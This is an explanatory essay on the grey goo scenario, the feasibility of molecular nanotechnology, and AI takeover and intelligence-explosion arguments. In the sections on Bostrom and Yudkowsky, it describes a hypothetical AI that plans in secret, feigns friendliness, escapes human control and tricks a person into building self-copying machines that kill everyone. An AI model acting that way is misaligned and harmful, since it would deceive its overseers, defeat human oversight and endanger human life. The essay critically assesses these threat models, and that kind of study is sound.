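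One of Freitas's other scenarios is also less reassuring than the heat calculation. Machines floating in the air could live on sunlight and carbon dioxide and block out the Sun. Starting from one machine, they would take 1.85 days to dim sunlight by 1 per cent, about the smallest change that instruments of the time could detect, and another 3.5 hours to block it completely. Freitas suggests that sensitive dust monitors could find them earlier, and that defenders could sweep the air with a net carried by tiny robots, launched in 88-kilogram loads from a million sites, but those robots would have to be ready beforehand. Freitas and Merkle concede that countermeasures would take significant effort to develop and deploy, and report that Joy objected to the idea of such a shield. The reassurance therefore holds only if the defenders' technology is about as good as the machines they are fighting.

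A writer on the website Edge found it extraordinary that Joy and Freitas could argue in such detail about a technology for which even the word "infancy" would be premature. The criticism is fair for the robots and nets, but the heat limit depends on how much energy a self-copying machine wastes, not on its particular design, so it will apply if anyone builds one.

### Why an accident is the least likely route

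In 1986, Drexler wrote that grey goo could come from "a simple laboratory accident". This is now the least plausible part of his scenario. A machine that works in a prepared chemical bath could not work anywhere else. Outside, it would have to find its own raw materials, break down thousands of different substances, extract energy from them, withstand sunlight and water, and still copy itself accurately. Each of these abilities is hard to engineer, and the machine would not gain any of them by escaping from the laboratory.

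Freitas also concluded that machines able to eat the living world would take a long, deliberate effort to build and are "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident". He made a partial exception for experiments that try to create general-purpose artificial life, perhaps by letting programs or machines evolve. Researchers might then produce a self-copying machine that could survive in the wild without having designed each of its abilities. For this reason, he called for an immediate international moratorium on building self-copying machines that forage for themselves, but exempted computer simulations. He also wanted satellites to watch the Earth's surface for unexplained heat.

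There is also little reason to build such a thing. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004), Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing works better without free-living copiers. A factory can keep specialised machines in fixed places and supply them from outside, as an ordinary factory does. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler compares such a factory to a desktop printer, a bulky box that stays in place. This design is simpler and more efficient, so nobody has a commercial incentive to do the difficult work of making a copier that can run wild. Researchers had begun to drop small self-copying systems from their plans more than ten years before 2004.

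This argument addresses accidental runaway copying but not deliberate attacks, because someone who wants a weapon has a reason to build self-copying machines, while a manufacturer does not. Drexler accepts that no physical law forbids runaway copying, and says the main danger is how people choose to use powerful technology under economic and military competition. The *Sydney Morning Herald* reported him as saying both that there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and that it might produce powerful weapons.

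He still thought he had been right to describe the risks along with the benefits, but he regretted the name "grey goo", which he found too catchy. He wrote that the scenario would have had a lower profile if he had called it "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". The scenario, which he called an "obsolete distraction", takes up two paragraphs and a note in his book, yet it came to dominate the public picture of the field. Scientists who worked on unrelated things under the field's name, such as coatings and sun creams, then had a reason to deny that his machines were possible at all.

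Grey goo was also a distraction in Britain, where Physics World recalled banner headlines about it after the Prince of Wales, now King Charles III, commented on nanotechnology. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering were studying nanotechnology for the government at the time. According to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003), many participants at a workshop for the study thought self-copying nanorobots were probably physically impossible. The final report said more cautiously that such machines were too far in the future to concern regulators. According to the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), the urgent need was for research into how nanoparticles affect health and the environment.

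The difference between the two verdicts matters because people can forget about an impossible machine but have to reassess a remote possibility from time to time, and more than twenty years have now passed.

### Could a machine beat a bacterium?

Besides copying itself, grey goo has to outcompete organisms that already live everywhere and eat nearly everything. Drexler thought this would be possible because evolution works by accident and with soft, unpromising materials, while engineers can plan ahead and use diamond.

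Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* answers that life is already very well suited to physics at very small scales. There, water behaves like a thick syrup, surfaces stick to each other, and Brownian motion, the constant battering by molecules, shakes every part. These conditions would hinder a rigid machine with gears and close tolerances, but cells make use of them. Their molecules are jostled into contact with each other and work by changing shape. Making grey goo would therefore require an entirely synthetic form of life that was better adapted to the Earth than existing life, which the article considered unrealistic for at least 20 years. Those 20 years have passed, and nobody has done it. The article claims only that evolved life would be very hard to improve on, not that Drexler's machines break any physical law.

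Chemistry gives a stronger version of the objection, which tries to show that a better copier would have to turn into a cell. Suppose that the machine has to take in mixed raw material and make exact products from it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. To pick out one molecule from many and make it react in one particular way, the machine needs a catalyst that can grip the molecule and then change shape, as enzymes do.
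2. A catalyst that changes shape has to have some weak bonds, so it works only at moderate temperatures, and at those temperatures it is always flopping about.
3. A rigid arm can't place atoms precisely with a flopping tool on the end of it.
4. So the machine needs flexible catalysts in water, and something like a cell's own machinery to make them. The rigid arms have nothing left to do except build more rigid arms.

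Diamond has further problems. The substances that could add carbon atoms to it at ordinary temperatures are so reactive that they would destroy any enzyme, so the work would have to take place in a vacuum. But gas would leak in with the material the machine takes from outside, and a pump small enough to remove the gas would use too much energy, if it could work at all. It is also hard to see how the machine could open a diamond shell to release a copy, since there is no way to remove carbon atoms from diamond at low temperature.

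The first step is the weakest. Researchers have simulated tools that place carbon atoms on diamond and look nothing like enzymes. If those tools work in practice, either they count as enzymes and the third step fails, or the machine doesn't need enzymes and the first step fails. A defender of the argument can object that the tools need a vacuum, but that is a different objection and needs its own proof.

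Another reply is that the argument rules out each change to biology separately, but a real design might make several at once. For example, energy could enter the vacuum chamber through a wire or a moving rod, so fuel molecules would not have to pass through the wall. This would remove one source of leaks, though carbon would still have to get in.

The most important reply for grey goo seems to be that a dangerous system doesn't have to outcompete living cells. It could use cells to feed and multiply, and add rigid machines only for jobs that cells can't do. Such a hybrid might never copy itself faster than a bacterium. The chemical argument is then still good evidence against a self-copying diamond machine that drives out all life, but it is little evidence against a dangerous engineered organism. Whether anyone could build molecular factories under controlled conditions is a separate question,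 since a factory doesn't have to survive in the wild.

### Life as a precedent

Self-copying systems have already transformed the Earth. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, writes that "something like grey goo" has happened at least twice. One case is the origin of life, after which self-copying chemistry spread over a lifeless planet. The other is the great oxygenation event, more than two billion years ago, when microbes that gave off oxygen as waste changed the atmosphere for all other life. He thinks a new form of grey goo that is easy to create and hard to defend against is plausible, and that the only good defence might be to prevent anyone from developing it.

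These precedents show that a self-copying system can alter a whole planet. The second also shows that such a system can do damage through its waste, without eating its rivals, much as Freitas's floating machines would kill by blocking sunlight. But neither resembles the accident in Drexler's book. The first living things had no competitors, and the oxygen-producing microbes, which did have them, changed the planet over many millions of years. Nielsen gives no mechanism for a fast version, so his examples support the possibility of grey goo much better than they support his view that people are "not so far" from being able to cause it.

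A warning from biology is in some ways more relevant. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but organisms use mostly one form of each. In December 2024, the biologist Kate Adamala and a large group of colleagues warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, which would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread with little to stop them. The group urged scientists not to create mirror bacteria. Nobody has created them, and researchers still disagree about how dangerous they would be.

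People who debate grey goo have compared it to mirror bacteria. Sceptics answer that mirror bacteria would be no more capable or efficient than ordinary ones, only harder for an immune system to deal with. This is true, but it weakens the argument that a rival to life has to be better engineered than the organisms that evolution produced. An organism of ordinary ability might do great harm if the defences of other organisms had evolved against something else. However, making mirror bacteria would take years of visible laboratory work, and the warning about them came long before anyone could make them.

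The accidental version of grey goo, by contrast, requires a large jump in how well artificial copiers compete with bacteria, not just the existence of a copier. The machines would have to go from depending on a prepared bath to beating living things in the open, without passing through a long series of feebler machines that could survive only on one kind of food or in one kind of place. Those feebler machines would alert people to the danger and let them practise their defences.

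Once a self-copying machine existed, steady doubling would be enough to produce a sudden outcome without another discontinuity. An attacker would not need the jump to happen by chance, but would need to be well ahead of the people building defences. Drexler's scenario was about nanotechnology and did not involve AI as attacker or defender.

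## An AI that builds nanomachines

Writers on AI risk changed grey goo from an accident into a deliberate attack, in which a hostile AI designs and releases self-copying machines. It then no longer matters that such machines are very unlikely to arise by mistake or that no manufacturer wants them. But the AI has to do quickly what nanotechnology researchers have failed to do for decades.

Bostrom outlined a takeover of this kind in *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's summary of the chapter, divides it into four phases. Researchers build an AI that becomes increasingly good at improving itself. The AI then takes over that work and becomes far more capable than people. Next it plans in secret, pretends to be friendly, and escapes from human control if it needs to. It acts openly only in the last phase, which Bostrom suggested might begin with self-copying nanotechnology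 or biotechnology that the AI had already spread around the world. Freitas's heat limit offers little protection here, because the machines could kill people without converting the whole living world. The scenario does assume that one AI gains an extreme lead, since Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined.

Yudkowsky gave the best-known version in *AGI Ruin* (2022). In it, an AI tricks someone into making a tiny factory, which builds better machines that copy themselves, spread through the air and kill everyone at once. He called these machines "diamondoid bacteria". The phrase sounds scientific, but he seems to have coined it, according to titotal's search of the literature in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023).

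Yudkowsky says he chose nanotechnology for this lower bound on a superintelligence's powers because researchers have analysed in some detail what it could physically achieve. The example also supports the claim that a sufficiently capable AI could not only kill people but soon manage without their infrastructure. A tiny factory able to make almost anything, including more factories, would remove the dependence on people that undermines the Skynet story. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, says in *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* that concrete scenarios also correct false assumptions, such as the assumption that governments would have time to respond.

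The scenario assumes a discontinuity in chemistry, because nobody can build such machines today, and another in the speed of research, because the AI has to build them without the years of experiments that people would need. No AI could build them if the chemistry is impossible, however intelligent it is. If the chemistry is possible but takes decades of laboratory work, the AI could not take people by surprise.

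### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Drexler argued about the chemistry in public with Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule. In *Scientific American* in 2001, Smalley claimed that self-copying mechanical nanobots were impossible. He argued that a reaction depends on all the atoms near it, so a machine would need many fingers to control them, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit. The fingers would also be sticky, bonding to the atom they were moving and often failing to release it.

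Drexler, Freitas, Merkle and several colleagues replied that many reactions involve only two reactants, so a surface can hold one and a single tool can hold the other. They agreed that stickiness would spoil some reactions but saw no reason to think it would spoil all. Their best example was the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. It joins molecules in an exact order without either problem, so neither can be fundamental.

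In a final exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley accepted that something like a ribosome could do precise chemistry. But he argued that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, and that nothing that works in water can make a silicon crystal or a piece of steel. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use instead. Drexler said they would need neither enzymes nor water, because a machine that holds molecules in position can keep them away from everything they should not react with. Smalley thought most reactions forced in this way would give the wrong product.

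Smalley's original claim was too strong, and the ribosome is a counterexample. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes the physicist Philip Moriarty, a critic of Drexler's plans, as saying that Smalley "misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis", the making of molecules by mechanical positioning. But the ribosome shows only that such assembly works for one family of molecules in water. By the end, Smalley and Drexler were disagreeing about whether an atom stays behind when a tool presses it against a dry surface and pulls away, which an experiment could test.

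### What experimenters have built

Researchers have been able to move single atoms for decades. In 1990, a team at IBM used the tip of a scanning microscope to slide xenon atoms across a surface and spell out the company's initials. In 2003, another team moved chosen silicon atoms using only mechanical force.

In the early 2000s, Freitas and Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration. It aimed to build a factory, possibly small enough for a desk, that turns simple raw materials such as natural gas into large products with every atom in its proper place. The group planned to place atoms on diamond, then build complex structures, then run many tools in parallel, and finally make a factory able to copy itself. It expected to finish all but the last step by 2023 and to have factories on the market by 2030. Yudkowsky had been even more optimistic, and titotal quotes his 1999 guess that molecular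 nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

The project produced mostly calculations. One paper simulated a tool that carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface. At this scale a tool can't grip anything by friction, so it has to form a bond with its cargo and break the bond at the right moment. In the simulation, the carbon pair bonded easily to the diamond, but pulling the tool away took less energy if the pair came off with it than if the pair stayed behind. A tool with a germanium tip failed in four runs out of five, and one with a silicon tip failed every time. His opponents' own results therefore showed the "sticky finger" problem Smalley had described. In a later simulation the germanium tool succeeded every time, which titotal, a computational physicist, found hard to believe.

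Moriarty led the only team that tried the experiments. He told titotal that they gave up on diamond after ten months, having produced only a few blurred images. The fine tip of the microscope kept losing its shape. On silicon, a gentle push into the surface often restores the tip, but a tip damaged on diamond has to be moved to a metal sample for repair and then moved back. The team had more success after switching to silicon, but it built a mechanical switch rather than placing atoms. Moriarty said that nobody had yet assembled even a crude three-dimensional structure with a microscope tip, and that the world was a "long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario. At the current pace, titotal guessed, a nanofactory would take at least 60 years, if it ever came, and the research on diamond was "fairly dead".

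It has since revived, on silicon. In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that they had placed carbon by mechanical force. They work for CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, and Freitas and Merkle are among the co-authors. Their scanning tunnelling microscope works upside down, with tool molecules standing upright on a silicon surface and a flat silicon chip hanging above them. Each tool carries two carbon atoms under a protective cap of iodine. The researchers first clear two reactive spots on the chip and remove the iodine from one tool. Then they turn off the voltage and lower the chip in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, pulling back after each step to take an image. Eventually the carbon bonds to the chip and comes away with it when they pull back.

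All this happens in a vacuum, four degrees above absolute zero. The group placed nine carbon pairs in the shape of an X and, in another sequence, built two chains of four carbon atoms side by side. The four steps of that sequence worked in 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent of attempts, which multiply to about a 70 per cent chance of getting all eight atoms right.

In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), Blue, Morin and colleagues, also at CBN, worked on bare silicon without preparing the spots. When they aimed at the middle of a pair of silicon atoms, the tool left its carbon behind only 54 per cent of the time, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. To remove silicon deliberately, they replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon, and the new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts. They used it to cut an L-shaped groove about ten atoms in size.

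These results answer the narrow question left over from 2003 by showing that a tool can release an atom on a dry surface, and with good preparation usually does. The results also make titotal's verdict on the field out of date, though titotal had suggested the diamond project might have achieved something useful if it had also looked at silicon. Both papers come from one company that hopes to sell the technology, and Blue and colleagues keep their data private as the company's property, so outsiders can't easily check their findings.

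A nanofactory is still very far off. The design in Drexler's calculation has up to 150 million atoms, or 75 million pairs. A machine that placed them one pair at a time would need an error rate of about one in 100 million to have an even chance of making a perfect copy. In the sequence with the chains, about one attempt in 15 failed. Correcting mistakes would relax the requirement, and Blue and colleagues have shown a first example by removing a stray atom. But each transfer uses up a tool molecule and requires several images, whereas Drexler assumed a million atoms a second. If titotal's figure of 60 years were right and an AI produced a nanofactory in five, that would be a 55-year discontinuity by AI Impacts' method, well above the group's threshold of ten years and far more than the laboratory record since 1990 would lead one to expect.

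### Can thinking replace the laboratory?

People who take the scenario seriously think only an AI could make such a jump, and that it would do so by thinking. The main argument against them is that laboratories are slow. As titotal points out, people have to order parts, prepare samples, repair equipment and work out why the last experiment failed. Theory can't replace all of this work, because nobody can solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for large systems, and even approximate simulations may run for weeks on a supercomputer. An AI that relies on human laboratories has to work at their pace. To avoid that, it would need an automated laboratory, which people would probably need more than a few years to build.

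Suppose that laboratory work accounts for a fifth of titotal's 60 years. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need 12 years. To finish in three, it would have to cut the laboratory work by three quarters. Better thinking can help with this too, since a good scientist chooses more informative experiments and runs many of them at once. The dispute is therefore about how many experiments a much better thinker would need.

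Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, took this up in a reply to titotal. He agreed that ordinary research would probably not produce such machines soon, but asked what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. His "wild guess" was a 50 per cent chance of some very powerful nanofactory, though only about 5 per cent for one made of diamond-like material. He imagined people serving only as the AIs' hands, and thought an automated laboratory might take a year or two. His scenario gave the AIs an obedient nation, so they would not be working in secret, and titotal thought someone there would probably warn the rest of the world. As titotal also noted, AIs that already command a nation hardly need nanotechnology to gain power, so the scenario is most plausible when it matters least to the argument for catastrophe.

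*AGI Ruin* cites the program AlphaZero as one of two reasons to expect that an AI would need few experiments. AlphaZero surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. But Go has exact rules that a computer can apply with very little computation, so the program could practise without physical experiments. Chemistry has no simulator that is both exact and so easy to run.

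The other point is about information. A yes-or-no observation can rule out up to half of the possibilities, weighted by how likely they are, so 20 perfectly chosen observations could in principle pick one design out of a million. This shows that human scientists are nowhere near the theoretical limit, but not how near a machine could come, and somebody still has to make the observations. Yudkowsky accepts that a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would cost too much. He infers that any AI able to build it must apply what it has learned elsewhere to problems it has never practised. This describes the AI that the scenario needs, but gives no evidence about how well an AI could apply its learning in this way. *Contra EY* (2022), a direct reply, also notes that he implies a rapid timetable without stating one.

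Proteins are the best evidence available. Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out what shape a protein folds into. Yudkowsky points out that they stopped asking after AlphaFold 2, an AI from Google DeepMind, learned to predict it. The program replaced months of laboratory work with a short computation, but it had learned from roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had determined over half a century.

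Designing new proteins has also become much easier. In 2025, Chai Discovery reported that its model Chai-2 had designed antibodies against 52 targets. The company tested no more than 20 designs for each target. About 16 per cent of the designs bound to their target, and half of the targets had at least one success. Older methods often required screening thousands of candidates or more. Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* describes a step from single molecules to whole viruses, in which Stanford researchers made 16 viruses with the help of an AI trained on genetic sequences. The 2025 preprint that first described such work concerned viruses that infect only bacteria, and the 16 were the successes among about 300 designs.

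In these cases AI has greatly reduced the number of experiments, but not to zero. Proteins are also a favourable case, because evolution has supplied millions of working examples to learn from. Nobody has a comparable archive for dry molecular machines, and the results from Ottawa suggest that theory cannot always make up for the lack of one. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the carbon's bond to the tool was only very slightly stronger than its bond to the chip. They could not tell from the calculation which would break, and in the experiment it was nearly always the bond to the tool. Prediction was more successful for the tool that removes silicon, where Blue and colleagues correctly expected the stronger carbon bond to help. An AI with better methods would presumably make more such predictions correctly, but a self-copying machine has many parts, and a few wrong predictions would be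 enough to stop it working.

### The exchange of September 2026

The argument reached the general news in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. For *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Scripps News asked several people how that would happen. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, suggested that a self-improving AI might not need a human accomplice, because it could start making its own life forms in "an autonomous biological laboratory". Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with doctorates in biology and computer science, answered that being able to design something doesn't mean being able to assemble it. He compared the task to building a Lego model without instructions. The order of the steps, the temperature and the surroundings all matter, he said, and one misplaced piece can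 ruin the whole. Otherwise, designing drugs would be easy. He added that laws and controls on supplies already keep most people from making chemical weapons, although the designs are public.

Xing's comparison is only partly right, because some biological parts, unlike Lego bricks, do assemble themselves. Proteins fold without instructions, and in the 1950s chemists mixed the separated parts of a plant virus and got working viruses back. But evolution had selected those parts because they fit together, and the parts of a new design haven't been selected this way. His remark about drugs is harder to answer, since most drugs that reach human trials fail even though they worked as intended in the test tube.

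Soares's laboratory doesn't remove the bottleneck either. Robots already carry out experiments in some laboratories, but people build, supply and repair the robots. A laboratory that could run without people would be a large achievement in itself, and would be more plausible near the end of a long period of automation than at the start of a sudden takeover.

### "It would find another way"

Defenders of the scenario have replies that don't depend on laboratories. One is that molecular machines must be possible because every cell is full of them. This is a good answer to anyone who calls all such machines impossible. Even titotal, who gives diamond-like nanofactories at most a 10 per cent chance of being possible, is more than 95 per cent confident that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria could exist.

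However, this reply weakens Yudkowsky's example, which was supposed to show how an AI could do without human infrastructure. The more its machines resemble ordinary life, the less able they are to replace that infrastructure. An engineered germ might kill people, but it could not run a power station or make computer chips. If the defender relies on biology, the AI still needs some other replacement for the human economy.

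More often, defenders say that the nanomachines are only an example and that a superintelligence would find something better. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* that chimpanzees asked how humans could wipe them out would probably not give all the right answers. Soares told Scripps News that he worries about an AI that can "start from almost nothing" and end up with weapons more advanced than any that exist. Xing called such arguments "handwaving". Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist of the AI Now Institute, said that it must be possible to disprove a scientific claim.

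The defenders are right that a general claim can survive the failure of an example. Anyone can predict that a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner without being able to predict the moves. But refuting the example should lower confidence in the claim, by an amount that depends on how much the example supported it. Suppose someone is 80 per cent sure that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, and thinks that if so, there is an even chance that nanomachines would be one way to do it. On learning that nanomachines can't work, they should lower their confidence to 67 per cent. If they had given nanomachines only a 10 per cent chance, they should lower it to 78 per cent. Anyone who says that the refutation changes nothing is implying that the scenario never supported the claim, in which case it should not have been offered as a lower bound.

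In the chess comparison, people trust the grandmaster to win because of a long record of games and because both players start with the same pieces. There is no record of superintelligences in conflict with humanity, and an AI that starts from almost nothing has far fewer resources than its opponent. The reply "it would find another way" answers critics who think that ruling out nanomachines removes the danger. It doesn't answer those who say that every route requires slow physical work, because that objection applies to unknown routes too. If the reply is used against every objection, the claim becomes untestable, because no finding about chemistry, laboratories or robots could count against it.

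Defenders of the nanotechnology scenario could predict how many attempts an AI of a given ability would need to design a working enzyme or a simple molecular machine, and experimenters could check. The results with proteins would support only part of their case. Until there are more such tests, the scenario gives little independent reason to expect a sudden catastrophe. Its plausibility depends almost entirely on the assumption that an AI will far surpass all of human science before anyone can respond.

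## An intelligence explosion inside one project

The usual explanation of how an AI could surpass human science so quickly is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each gain makes the next one faster. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beat people at every intellectual task could design even better machines, and an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

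Many writers call this process recursive self-improvement, but they mean different things by it. METR (2026), a research group that tests advanced AI systems, found that some people use the phrase for any feedback from AI to its own development. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for development without human help. It has been happening for years under the loosest definition but hasn't begun under the strictest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI agents, people and computers can form the feedback loop together, provided that each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for the next, so the popular image of a program rewriting its own code is too narrow.

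### The debate of 2008

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the intelligence explosion on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky's main evidence came from evolution. In a few million years, steady natural selection gave humans brains about three times the size of chimpanzees' but similar in structure, and this change had a disproportionately large effect on the world. He concluded that improvements to a mind needn't bring diminishing returns, at least around the human level.

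Yudkowsky then argued that an AI able to redesign itself would create a feedback loop. People have improved their tools, schools and scientific methods, but always with the same brains, whereas such an AI would improve the intelligence that makes the improvements. He thought this process would either stop quickly or accelerate sharply, because a moderate pace would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. He compared this process to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking uranium and graphite in layers. Each layer was much like the last, but the chain reaction sustained itself only once each neutron produced, on average, at least one successor. He expected that one small project could set off such an explosion in intelligence and leave the rest of the world behind within weeks or even hours.

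Hanson replied that progress comes mostly from many small innovations, which spread between firms through trade, copying and the movement of workers. One project would therefore have to out-invent everyone else combined. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who planned in the early 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968, Engelbart demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and video conferencing, but his laboratory did not take over even the computer industry. Yudkowsky answered that the tools had not made Engelbart any smarter, so the feedback loop was too weak for his case to be a fair test.

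Hanson also expected a sharp change. He estimated that the economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people were hunter-gatherers, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after they industrialized. The first transition multiplied the growth rate by more than 250, and the second by 60. Another change of that size would make the economy double every few weeks or months. He thought computer copies of human brains might cause it, and that the gains would spread across the whole economy. Two transitions are very little to extrapolate from, and the oldest figures are rough reconstructions. But if Hanson is right, the historical record supports a sudden acceleration but not a takeover by one project.

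Later events have favoured Hanson on whether one project would pull far ahead, since several large companies, each spending billions of dollars, have stayed within months of each other. Yudkowsky did better on how general a single method could be, since one kind of program now writes essays, proofs and software. Hanson could answer that these programs learned from text that millions of people wrote.

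A panel set up by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2009 reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" (quoted in Yampolskiy 2021, *AI Risk Skepticism*). Eric Horvitz, then the association's president, had convened the panel. In September 2026, he was one of 22 co-authors of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues 2026). The paper argues that preliminary evidence suggests an explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one.

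### Would the loop start suddenly?

In Bostrom's ratio, the rate at which an AI improves equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so. He described a crossover, after which the AI supplies most of that effort. Suppose that from then on, effort grows in proportion to the AI's intelligence. If difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If difficulty also rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence increases by the same amount each year. Growth is faster than exponential only if difficulty falls. Bostrom gave reasons why it might fall, but had no measurements.

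Christiano applied his argument about slightly worse systems to the loop. Before there is an AI that is very good at improving AI, there will probably be one that is mediocre at it and has already sped up research. He answered the comparison with chimpanzees by arguing that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build a technological civilisation, so a large gain remained available until human ancestors happened upon it. AI companies look for useful abilities at every step, so they should find such gains earlier. This answer holds only if developers can tell where to find them, and language models acquired many of their abilities from training to predict text, without their developers planning each one.

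Garfinkel distinguishes the sudden arrival of AGI from explosive change afterwards, and a feedback loop explains the second much better than the first. Machines have long helped people design better machines, and AI can take over research one task at a time, as it has so far. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit whole files.

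Gradual automation can still lead to a steep rise at the end, though. Suppose AI does some share of the research instantly, and people divide their time among the remaining tasks:

speed of research = 1 / (1 − share done by AI)

If AI does 50 per cent of the research tasks, research is twice as fast. At 90 per cent it is ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times, so automating the last few tasks speeds up research far more than automating the first few. Christiano replies that people are unlikely to hold research back so much just before AI replaces them. Shortly before AI can do the last tasks better than people, it can probably do them slightly worse, and a company in a hurry would let it.

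In a 2024 article in *Philosophical Studies*, the philosopher David Thorstad made a broader case against an intelligence explosion. He argued that good ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones. For example, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. One component that is hard to improve can also hold back a whole system, and physics limits how far chips can shrink. Thorstad added that computers have become exponentially faster, while their performance at chess, weather forecasting and other tasks has risen only roughly linearly.

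The last point depends on the scale. On the Elo scale used in chess, every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so a straight line is an exponential rise in the odds. Nobody disputes that physical limits would eventually stop an explosion, but that doesn't mean they would stop it at a harmless level. The evidence from chips is stronger but not conclusive. As *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains, progress can accelerate even while improvements take more and more work, if the amount of work that people and machines can do grows faster than the difficulty. An AI project could create additional AI researchers, while the chip industry had to find human ones.

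### The condition for acceleration

Economists have a standard model of innovation that reduces much of this dispute to two numbers. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI software, which includes training methods, data and code but not chips. Let A be the level of the software, measured so that A doubles when a given result needs half as much computing. Let E be the amount of research effort. Then:

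growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

The constant c sets the timescale. The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers help. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder. If β is 0.5, each time A doubles, a fixed group of researchers slows to 71 per cent of its previous pace.

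While people do the research, E depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, E depends on A, because software that needs half the computing lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. With E proportional to A, the formula becomes (with a new constant):

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

The growth rate rises with A if the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1. If r equals 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the difficulty makes the growth rate fall as A rises.

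Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so that r is 1.2. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, about 1.07, so every doubling takes about 93 per cent as long as the one before. The time for ten doublings, an improvement of about a thousandfold, is:

1 + 0.933 + 0.933² + … + 0.933⁹ ≈ 7.5 times the first doubling time

If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.75. Every doubling then takes about 15 per cent longer than the last, and ten of them take about 20 times as long as the first. Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months for the first doubling, from a recent estimate of how fast software improves the efficiency of training. On that basis the three cases look like this:

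| β (with λ = 0.6) | r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 months | 34 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 16 months | 91 months |

The table counts against Yudkowsky's claim that the loop must either die out quickly or run away. The loop does one or the other in the long run, but over the first thousandfold improvement the accelerating case is less than three times as fast as the fading one. The table also weakens a common objection to AI risk, listed by Yampolskiy, that a soft takeoff would leave years to prepare. The takeoff here leaves between three and eight years, and governments often need that long to pass and apply a law in this field.

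### A steep curve without a jump

On an ordinary chart, the curve for r = 1.2 seems to rise almost vertically at the end, because the tenth doubling accounts for half the total height but takes only about 7 per cent of the time. Plain exponential growth looks almost the same, since its tenth doubling takes 10 per cent of the time. Both curves are smooth everywhere when magnified.

There is also no discontinuity by AI Impacts' method, which counts years of progress at the old rate. After ten doublings, the software in the accelerating case is only about 11 months ahead of steady growth. Even if progress became ten times as fast as today, a company that released a new system every month would beat the old trend by nine months each time, far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. But if the company released nothing for a little over 13 months at that pace, its next release would look like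 a ten-year discontinuity to outsiders, although its staff would have seen only smooth progress.

If r stayed above 1 forever, the formula would imply infinitely good software in a finite time. When r is 1.2, that time is about 15 times the first doubling time. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. They define an intelligence explosion more modestly, as years of advances compressed into months or less.

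A real discontinuity could still occur when AI takes over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a piece of text about as long as a short word). In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, whereas such companies employ a few thousand people. If effective research effort rose a thousandfold overnight and λ were 0.6, progress would become about 60 times as fast.

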